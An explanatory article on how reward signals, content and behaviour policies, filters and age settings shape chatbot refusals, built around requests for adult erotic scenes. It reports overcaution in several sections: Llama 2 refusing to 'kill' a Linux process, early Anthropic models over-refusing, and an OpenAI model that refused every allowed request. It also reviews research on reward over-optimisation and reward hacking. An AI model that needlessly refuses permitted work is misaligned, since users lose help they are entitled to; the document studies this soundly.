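# How reward signals shape what chatbots refuse and what content they produce

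## How a chatbot comes to accept or refuse a request

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok run on a large language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives, one word or piece of a word at a time. A request may get a full answer, a partial one, or a refusal, which declines all or part of the request. Several components together determine the outcome. The company behind the chatbot first trains the model in stages, and the later stages use a reward signal, which is any score given to an answer during training that makes similar answers more or less likely. The company then adds written instructions, filtering programs and account settings around the trained model, which it can change without retraining the model.

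A request for a love scene between two consenting adult characters can show what each layer contributes. In many countries adults may lawfully read and write such scenes, yet chatbots often decline to produce them. Divya (2025) reported in *OpenAI May Roll Out ChatGPT Adult Mode In 2026* that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had acknowledged that its models often block explicit conversations even where the user could legally find the same material elsewhere. Developers also differ in what they allow. Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, have had access to erotica for some time, according to Shrivastava in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests in September 2026 and that a planned adult mode had no launch date.

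According to thezvi's summary of OpenAI's February 2025 rules, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, sexual content involving minors is the only class under an absolute ban, which covers even translating or editing text that the user supplies. Erotica is classed as sensitive material, which the model may produce in some contexts. Sexual content is therefore a useful test of a developer's control over its model, because a developer that loosens its rules for adults must still block sexual content involving minors, and the first change can weaken the second restriction. Shrivastava recounts researchers' reports that users had prompted Grok to make sexually suggestive images of people who appeared to be minors.

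### What training contributes

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The *RLHF Book*, an online textbook on model training, gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied the right name and then continued with scraps of old news and a note about the calendar. A base model that receives a request for a love scene might write one, or it might continue with a list of other writing prompts or a forum argument about whether such scenes belong in novels. It has no settled habit of complying or refusing, but it can write the scene if its training text included enough fiction of that kind. The later stages of training mostly regulate this existing ability.

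The standard sequence for those later stages comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI derived InstructGPT from its earlier GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that checked, among other things, how well candidates recognised potentially harmful answers. The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and it usually comes before reinforcement learning. The model learns to respond to requests like the one for a love scene as the contractors did in their examples, whether they apologised or wrote a scene that stops at the bedroom door.

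In the second stage, contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. Ouyang and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer the raters would prefer. The model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.

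That score does not record why raters preferred one answer to another. If one answer to a prompt is an apology and another is a tender, non-explicit scene, the reward model should give the higher score to whichever raters tended to prefer. It can learn from the comparisons to treat mild scenes differently from explicit ones only if they include both. Raters also disagree with each other. Any two of the InstructGPT contractors agreed on a comparison 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. That figure covers all kinds of prompts, and agreement on sexual ones could well be lower.

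In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model trained on about 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked answers. It produced an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the model's internal weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, kept it from changing too much in pursuit of a high score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to the *RLHF Book*, fine-tuning pushes the model towards a particular text piece by piece, while RLHF compares whole answers and also shows the model which kinds to avoid. The model can learn to refuse requests through either method.

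The effect was large for so little data. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. Those preferences would include what makes a good answer to a request for a love scene. When the team evaluated the finished models, it had contractors mark answers with sexual or violent content, as one sign of possible harm in a deployed product.

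Developers still use this sequence but have added to it. The *RLHF Book* describes current practice as many rounds of fine-tuning, preference training and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores an answer by checking whether it is correct. That method suits mathematics and programming. No program can check a love scene for correctness, so the score for this kind of request has to come from someone's preferences or from written rules.

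Written rules have replaced some of the human feedback used in safety training. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a method in which a second language model judges each answer against short statements, for instance that the answer contains disallowed content or is judgmental towards the user. A formula turns those judgements into a rule-based reward, which OpenAI adds to the score of a reward model trained for helpfulness alone. The company says it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4. It argues mainly that collecting human feedback on routine, repetitive questions is inefficient. Existing feedback may also go out of date when the safety rules change, whereas a developer can quickly edit or add a written rule. The model still needs further training before an edited rule affects its behaviour.

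### What the developer allows, and how the chatbot should respond

These rewards depend on two separate sets of decisions by the developer. The written content policy sorts requests and material into allowed and disallowed. The behaviour policy sets how the model should respond to each category, whether by complying, refusing briefly, or declining with care. In OpenAI's description of rule-based rewards, requests for instructions to commit a violent crime and requests for advice on self-harm are both disallowed, but they call for different refusals. For the violent crime, the model should give a short apology and say plainly that it cannot help. For self-harm, it should also acknowledge the person's emotional state when it refuses.

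For the love scene, the content policy determines whether explicit sex is permitted. If it is not, the behaviour policy determines whether the user gets an apology or a milder scene. The February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, includes almost the same case (OpenAI, 2025). A user asks for a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train. OpenAI marks a flat refusal and a scene without explicit detail as compliant, and an explicit scene as a violation. In the example beside it, a user asks what happens during intercourse, and OpenAI marks a factual biological answer as compliant and a refusal as a violation.

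These examples illustrate the two kinds of error counted in later measurements. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the developer's own rules allow, such as the question about intercourse. Under-refusal means answering a request that those rules forbid, such as the one for the explicit version of the train story. Because developers' rules differ, an explicit scene that counts as under-refusal under the February 2025 Spec could be the intended answer from a developer that permits erotica. The two errors need to be counted together because a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless, as OpenAI observes in its post on rule-based rewards.

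In the train story, a refusal and a mild scene would both comply with the rule, so knowing the rule is not enough to predict which one a user will get, which depends on training. The rule's wording is also somewhat unclear. It forbids erotica except in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" where it is appropriate, and a short story is surely creative. Fortune (2025) read the update as permitting written erotica in appropriate contexts, but the worked example excludes explicit detail.

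Even a clear rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not fully follow the document and explains why. OpenAI usually writes the rules up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind them. Training can also produce unintended behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation that users bring. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new cases. For example, a model that has learned to decline whenever certain sexual words appear would pass many tests on erotica but wrongly refuse a student's biology question that contains those words.

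### What the surrounding product contributes

After training, an operator can change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining it by using a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The operator may be the developer or another company that builds an application on the model. A homework tutor's system prompt can rule out love scenes altogether. Whether a romance-writing application can switch explicit scenes on depends on which instructions take priority. In the February 2025 Spec, OpenAI gave the rule on erotica its highest level of authority, which neither application developers nor users can override. A later edition, apparently from December 2025, divides that level in two, according to a partial copy on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. Some rules are fixed for every use of the model, while OpenAI can vary others through its own system messages, according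 to the product or to user characteristics such as age.

A filter is a separate program that blocks or replaces a request or answer and leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. It can stop the request for a love scene before the model receives it, or remove the finished scene before the user sees it. OpenAI says in the Spec that it may block specific requests or monitor for unusual activity at this level, and that the document does not cover such measures. Products may also display a warning and let the conversation continue. *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, says that people had been exchanging sexual messages with ChatGPT and ignoring the warnings in the app. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with a product in which one component flags text that another still produces.

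Account settings can change the outcome before the user has typed anything. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from patterns of use, login times and the age of the account, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pospone nuevamente el modo adulto de ChatGPT* (2026). An adult misclassified as a minor can correct the mistake through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or an identity document. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI commits to applying its under-18 rules whenever it is unsure of someone's age. These rules call for extra care with romantic or sexualised roleplay and with explicit content. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI went further in August 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens, a version without romantic language for every minor it can detect.

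That caution also restricts some adults. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* mentions adult users who complained that ChatGPT had identified them as teenagers. Such a mistake can reach the model because, according to the December 2025 copy of the Spec, the system can attach a note to a conversation with an instruction to follow the under-18 principles. Two adults could then send the same request for a love scene to a model with the same weights, and one could receive a gentle scene and the other a refusal.

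### Why a refusal does not reveal its cause

A user who sees a refusal usually cannot tell which layer caused it. An apology that the model learned in fine-tuning can read like one that follows from a system prompt, or like a stock sentence that a filter substitutes for the answer. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that users may not know that system or developer messages exist. Asking the chatbot does not help much, because its explanation is also a generated answer, and OpenAI writes in its 2026 account that a model rarely has information about the safeguards outside it. In *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user reports that ChatGPT had ruled out explicit content for good, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just announced erotica for adults.

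Researchers outside the companies face a similar obstacle. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* explains that contracts with data suppliers often restrict the release of the comparisons behind a reward model. Releasing the reward model would bring a company more exposure and trouble than benefit, since few outsiders know how to study one. Most evidence therefore covers only part of the system. Theory can show what a given reward should favour, and training experiments can show what happens when only the reward changes. Measurements inside models can show how the weights produce a refusal. Developers' accounts can show how rewards have failed in real products, and studies of user feedback can show what happens when users supply the score. Product histories can show what companies change after training, and outside audits can show what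 all the layers do together.

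## What the theory of reward training predicts about refusal

A developer that knew exactly how its reward model scores refusals and answers could calculate how often the trained chatbot should, in theory, refuse. The calculation needs one formula to turn raters' choices into scores and another to turn scores into probabilities.

### From preferences to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same request, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

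P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The sigmoid function converts any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study, used a version in which raters picked the best of four texts. The researchers had found that people struggled to give consistent marks on an absolute scale.

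Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes none of them. A refusal's score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same request. The size of the gap also doesn't distinguish how strongly raters feel from how many of them agree. If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of refusing, the fitted gap is about 0.4 points, whether every rater leans slightly towards refusing or 60% of them are adamant.

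### From scores to refusal rates

In the reinforcement learning stage, the chatbot trains to maximise

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and averages it over the new model's answers. The number β scales the penalty. For example, an answer that becomes ten times as likely incurs a penalty of 2.3β points. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what raters have judged. They expected incoherent text without the penalty.

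This objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues give as

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so the score minus the penalty must be the same for every answer. Rearranging that condition gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula and describes it as the starting model tilted by the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

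Suppose a model refuses a borderline request, such as one for a love scene that might turn explicit, 10% of the time. The odds of refusing are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. If every refusal scores 1 point above every answer and β = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of e² (about 7.4) to 0.82, which is a refusal rate of about 45%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

| Refusal rate before training | Refusal score minus answer score | β | Refusal rate at the optimum |
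|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 | 1 | 23% |
| 10% | +1 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 10% | +1 | 0.25 | 86% |
| 10% | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 1% | +1 | 0.5 | 7% |

Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 nearly doubles the refusal rate, even though the raters' preferences have not changed. Reversing the sign of the gap almost eliminates refusals. The formula applies equally when the sign is reversed by mistake, as when a coding error at OpenAI reversed a reward.

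Real refusals vary in score, so the odds of refusal depend on the average of e^(r/β) over refusals relative to the same average over answers. The highest-scoring refusals contribute most to the refusal average. Suppose one refusal in ten scores 2 points above the answers and the rest score half a point below them. Refusals are then worse than answers on average, but with β = 0.5 the refusal rate still rises from 10% to about 39%. A single polite template that raters like could therefore be enough to raise the refusal rate.

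The formula also covers rules that permit several responses, such as the refusal and the mild scene that OpenAI accepted for the steamy train story. If both get the same reward, training preserves the ratio between them, so a model that started with nine refusals for every mild scene keeps producing them at nine to one. GX-Chen et al. (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this kind of objective can concentrate probability on a few answers, whatever algorithm the developer uses. Equal rewards and a small β are two common settings in which this happens. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to expect further narrowing under yes-or-no rewards, which is that a real network often cannot represent the exact optimum and, with a small β, tends to produce only a handful of valid outputs. One stock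 refusal may then replace the other acceptable replies.

### How far real training follows the formula

The first prediction is that small differences in score can change refusal rates greatly. The values of β in the table are on the high side. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to a standard deviation of 1 and used β = 0.1 or 0.03 for summarising text. At 0.03, a gap of only a tenth of a standard deviation multiplies the odds of refusal by 28, which would raise a 10% refusal rate to about 76%.

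Real training usually stops short of that. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their models with the calculated optimum on a test task, a significant gap remained after two million training samples, although longer training closed most of it. Some current training has no such optimum because it drops the KL penalty. *LEEPS* (2026), for instance, describes experiments with β set to zero. The formula would then put all the probability on the top-scoring answers, and the actual refusal rate depends on how long training runs and how large its steps are.

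A second calculation suits the early part of training better. In each small step, a feature's frequency changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward across answers to the same prompt. For refusals, this covariance equals p(1 − p) times the average score gap, where p is the current refusal rate. With a one-point gap, it is 0.09 at a refusal rate of 10%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%, so the refusal rate changes fastest when the model refuses half the time.

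Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested forecasts of this kind. They retrained a reward model to reward headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than before. They fixed their forecasts before starting 54 training runs on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The analysis excluded two of the eight edits, which made answers run to the length limit. For the other six, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which the six starting models agreed. The forecasts also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length.

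However, the changes were much smaller than the optimum predicts. After 200 steps, the response was about a quarter of what β = 0.005 implies, and in longer runs it levelled off at roughly half. Wang and colleagues suspect that training contains a hidden extra penalty, but this explanation fitted increases in reward but not cuts. They recommend the method for forecasting refusals, though they did not test it on refusals. On this evidence, a developer could reasonably trust the predicted direction of a change in refusals, at least over a short run, and use the predicted size as a rough guide.

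### Answers that the model never samples

At a refusal rate of 100%, p(1 − p) is zero, so the reward exerts no push, however highly the reward model would have scored an answer. This is because reinforcement learning scores only what the model produces. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If every response is a refusal with the same score, none is above or below average. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update, which leaves only the KL penalty, if there is one.

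Training can end far from the optimum. If a model answers a harmless request once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model scores answers 4 points above refusals, the formula with β = 0.5 predicts that the trained model will answer about 75% of the time. But a group of eight samples from the original model has less than a 1% chance of containing an answer. On average, training would need more than a hundred such groups, from that prompt or similar ones, to get one answer to score.

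Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showing that training is slow whenever the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. The minimum time for a given improvement grows as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times as long. Even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can train a language model more slowly than an inaccurate one that spreads its scores further apart. The same reward model can also work well for one language model and badly for another, so a reward that fixes over-refusal in one chatbot might do little for a chatbot that refuses more uniformly.

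The supporting experiments concern mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that a model had solved in all of 512 attempts or in none. Training on these problems produced no learning signal from the reward, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to discard any prompt whose sampled answers all score the same. If a chatbot refuses everything in some category, this would remove the prompts on which it needs correction.

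Blanket refusal therefore does not correct itself, and researchers have trained a model into refusing every safe request. If refusals differ in score, the model can still learn which refusals score higher, but not how to answer. The KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, which helps only if the starting model answered requests. A developer can also supply the missing answers through supervised fine-tuning. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the *RLHF Book*, Lambert warns that over-refusal can be hard to remove from a model that has already been through much of this training, and says that starting again from the base model is often best.

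### Weights shared between requests

The formula treats each prompt separately, so a reward for refusing to write an explicit scene changes the odds for that request but not for a question about contraception. That would require a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every possible prompt. Razin and colleagues use this simplification, which they call a tabular policy, in some of their proofs because fast training is otherwise difficult to guarantee. A real chatbot uses the same weights to answer all prompts, so an update that makes it more likely to refuse the explicit request also changes weights it uses to answer the question about contraception.

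A reward given in one context should also change behaviour in others. Developers want some of this spread, since they can't train on every wording of a forbidden request. It can also be unwelcome, as when a habit of mentioning goblins spread through OpenAI's models from the setting that had rewarded it. Spread could also end a model's blanket refusal in one category, if training on similar requests makes an occasional answer more likely there. The mathematics gives no general rule for how far a change will spread or which requests it will reach, because that depends on which prompts the network processes in similar ways, and the reward formula doesn't describe this.

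### Pushing a score too far

The calculations so far assume that the score is accurate. But a reward model only approximates the raters' choices, which in turn only approximate what the developer wants. Over-optimisation occurs when training optimises an imperfect score so heavily that the quality it was meant to measure first improves and then gets worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimised model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores don't fully measure what the developer wants.

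Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurement on which later work builds. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the raters. Its choices between pairs of answers served to train smaller proxy reward models, and the team then trained chatbots against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell as the proxy score continued to climb. For reinforcement learning it followed the curve

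gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger proxy models gave higher peaks, as did more comparisons, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given distance. It worked like stopping training earlier, a result that Gao and colleagues thought might depend on their settings.

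Because the gold scores came from a model, the experiment could not show when human ratings would have started to fall. But the same general pattern has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the pattern across several training methods and in systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the best score. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less.

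More data also helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found a close fit. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, 500 times as much data would give only about 1.4 times the improvement. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training one, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning in every detail. It still suggests that a developer should let the model move further from its starting point only as the number of comparisons grows, and then only slightly.

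A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward model that seems sound can produce this failure. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two appear 49% of the time each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but an irrelevant feature gives it the highest score. Checking ordinary samples would seldom reveal the error, but strong optimisation shifts probability to the rare answer. That answer could be a needless refusal if raters had favoured cautious wording on dangerous requests and the reward model had learned to reward the wording itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls for reward models that stay reliable on the outputs that training will make more likely,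 as well as on the existing labels.

### Which feature the model learns

Even if every training answer is scored correctly, the scores do not fully determine what the model learns. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The scores fit two explanations. The models may have learned to copy because raters rewarded accuracy and copied sentences are usually accurate, or some raters may have used copying as a quick check for accuracy and rewarded it directly.

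Wang and colleagues met a related difficulty when they tried to measure the incentive for a single feature by deleting it from an answer, leaving the rest unchanged and recording how far the score fell. Forecasts based on these measurements explained only 50% of the size of the changes, and only 7% for length. Longer answers had gained because they tended to contain features that the edited reward model rewarded. Refusals could also gain from a reward for brevity or politeness, even if the reward model neither rewarded nor penalised refusing itself.

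The KL divergence cannot show which behaviour changed, because it measures only how far the probabilities have moved. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while barely increasing the KL. Some evidence points to simple features such as length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, rely more heavily on such features.

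Reward training can teach a chatbot to refuse a request because of a single word. Lambert recalls that some chatbots of 2023, including Meta's Llama 2, refused harmless requests because of words like "kill". When one user wanted to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), the chatbot declined to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". If nearly all the training prompts containing "kill" were about violence, a chatbot that refused every prompt with that word would have earned almost the same reward as one that refused only the violent requests. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone, because the choice of training data and the system prompt also contributed.

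## Training experiments that change the reward and count refusals

Training experiments can check these predictions. Researchers change the reward, keep the rest of training as constant as they can, and count the harmless requests the finished model refuses and the harmful ones it answers. The most detailed experiments come from OpenAI, but they address a problem researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, described in 2022.

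### Separate ratings for helpfulness and harm

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of comparisons from crowdworkers. For helpfulness, the workers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, which training treated as the worse answer. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The two sets can favor opposite answers, for example when a user asks for help planning a bank robbery. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance at predicting choices in the other.

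A large reward model trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data could learn to judge both. But many early chatbots in the project gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues scored one chatbot's answers to helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately. Its harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the rating data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

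The team thought this was easy to explain, because a model can score very well on hostile prompts by recognising them and replying that it can't answer, which is simpler to learn than being useful. The method of collecting ratings made the problem worse. Each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so after the first turn the data contained few good replies to harmful requests. The model could learn from the ratings what to avoid, but not how to explain what was wrong with a request or talk the user out of it. Little else held the model back, since the KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and the team thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

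Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues reported reward scores and crowdworkers' preferences, not refusal rates, so it is unclear how much this reduced refusals. Anthropic's next method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), began with models trained with human feedback for helpfulness alone. A language model guided by written principles then supplied the judgements about harm.

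### Building a reward from yes-or-no judgements

OpenAI's researchers wanted more detailed rules than that. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that an instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the language model to decide what counts as harmful. Human raters also fill gaps in their instructions with their own judgement. In one of the team's experiments, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

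The team broke its behaviour policy into 21 propositions that are each true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it states an inability to comply. Every request calls for full compliance, a hard refusal (the short apology that OpenAI wants for violent crime) or a soft refusal (the more sympathetic reply for self-harm). The required response determines how each proposition counts, so a complete answer is desirable if the request is allowed and unacceptable if it calls for a hard refusal.

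OpenAI used a language model fine-tuned only to be helpful to judge the propositions, because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content. The reward uses the probability that this model, the grader, assigns to "yes". Researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions so that its judgements matched theirs more closely. The largest grader averaged 94% accuracy on these answers, and the smallest averaged 44%.

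Mu and colleagues combined the judgements with the helpfulness score in a weighted sum:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a probability between 0 and 1, and each w is a weight that sets how many points a definite "yes" adds or removes. Most φ terms are single propositions, but five combine propositions into an overall grade, from ideal to disallowed. The sum has 18 to 23 terms, depending on the required response.

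To set the weights, the team took about 6,700 prompts and had a model write four answers to each. For a forbidden request, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the disallowed content. The rules determine the correct ranking, so nobody had to rate these answers by hand. For each pair, the fitting procedure reduces the loss

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

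The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model scores a disallowed answer 3 points above a perfect refusal, the weighted judgements must score the refusal 4 points higher than the disallowed answer to bring the loss to zero. The weights therefore correct the biases of one particular helpfulness model, and a developer that replaces that model should fit them again.

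The reward has so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and the developer can test it before training a chatbot on it. On comparisons set aside for testing, the helpfulness score alone did not separate perfect refusals from flawed refusals or disallowed answers, but the combined reward ranked them correctly in most cases. With the largest grader, the combined reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 1.5% of comparisons for allowed requests and 0.3% for hard refusals. With the smallest grader, those error rates were 33% and 5%. A weak grader thus makes most of its mistakes on allowed requests, and the chatbots trained with smaller graders refused allowed requests more often.

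### Fewer needless refusals, but more unsafe answers

The main experiment compared three chatbots, each about the size of GPT-4. The first was trained only for helpfulness. The second was also trained on safety ratings from people who knew the content and behaviour policies and scored answers from 1 to 7. The third was trained with the rules instead of those ratings. Researchers on the team judged the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot produced them. The test prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A separate automated test used 790 WildChat prompts that OpenAI's moderation model flagged as unsafe.

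| Training | Safe answers, human evaluation | Allowed requests not refused, human evaluation | F1 | Safe answers, WildChat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The rating-trained model refused about one allowed request in seven. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it apologised and said it couldn't assist, while the other two models answered. The rules removed most of these refusals. Scores on four tests of general knowledge and language ability stayed about the same for all three models.

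Mu and colleagues base their claim of success on F1, the harmonic mean of the two human-evaluation percentages. F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight, but a developer may not. By the table's figures, the rule-trained model leads only if one percentage point of unsafe answers counts for less than about 4.5 points of over-refusal. A developer would probably give far more weight to sexual content involving minors and less to mild profanity, and a single F1 score cannot reflect both choices.

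The human evaluation also understates how often forbidden requests got unsafe answers. By the paper's definition, the safety percentage covers all answers, and the models should have answered 283 of the 353 prompts. If all of the rule-trained model's unsafe answers came from the 70 prompts that called for refusal, its failure rate on those would be around 14%. With so few prompts, the true rate could be quite different.

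The WildChat test is larger, and its results are less favourable to the rule-trained model, which gave unsafe answers 4.0% of the time, against 0.2% for the rating-trained model. With Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the grader, the rates were 4.8% and 1.2%. The size of the gap depends on the grader, but the rule-trained model was less safe under both. This weakens the paper's claim that the two methods achieve comparable safety.

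A developer can choose a different balance between the two errors. Raising the share of forbidden requests in training made the model safer but increased over-refusal, as the theory suggests. Adding the rules to reward models that favoured refusal cut over-refusals by 16% when the reward model was trained on human safety ratings and by 10% when it was trained on outdated safety data. When researchers set the weights by hand and then multiplied them by ten, the resulting model was about as safe as the one trained with human ratings but over-refused much less.

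### The model that refused every allowed request

The rating-trained model in the table was a second attempt. The first got a perfect safety score by refusing every allowed request in the evaluation set.

Mu and colleagues traced the fault to missing comparisons. They had told raters to collect varied answers to each prompt, but had not specified how many answers to allowed requests should be refusals. Only a third of the data for these requests included a badly rated refusal. Well-rated refusals outnumbered badly rated ones by three to one, and the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

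Nearly equal scores do not fully explain a refusal rate of 100%, because equal rewards would preserve the model's initial mix of answers and refusals. Training on forbidden requests, where refusals scored clearly higher, probably also made the model refuse allowed requests, since it uses the same weights for both. The published results fit this explanation but do not rule out others.

To repair the data, the team replaced one imperfect answer to every allowed request with a refusal from a list of about 50 they had written by hand. The retrained model answered most allowed requests but still over-refused more than the others. The team had noticed the problem only after a complete run of reinforcement learning. Measuring the reward model's general accuracy might not have exposed it, since so little of the data concerned safety. Comparing the average scores of answers and refusals on allowed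 requests, as the team did afterwards, would be a better check.

Rule-based rewards avoid this failure because they penalise a needless refusal whenever the model produces one in training. However, they depend on requests being labelled correctly. An automatic classifier decided whether each training prompt called for compliance or refusal, and human labels agreed with 85% of its "comply" labels and 90% of its "hard refusal" labels. A wrong label applies the wrong rules, so the reward can favour an apology in reply to a harmless question.

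### A gap in the example policy on sexual content

The content policy printed with the rule-based reward study has two categories for sexual material. The model should comply with requests to classify, translate or summarise such material, or to discuss it for education. It should give a hard refusal to requests for illegal sexual content, such as content involving minors. Neither category covers a lawful explicit scene between adults. Mu and colleagues say that the policy is only an example and does not reflect any real one, but the gap shows that the method depends on an earlier decision about how the model should handle such requests.

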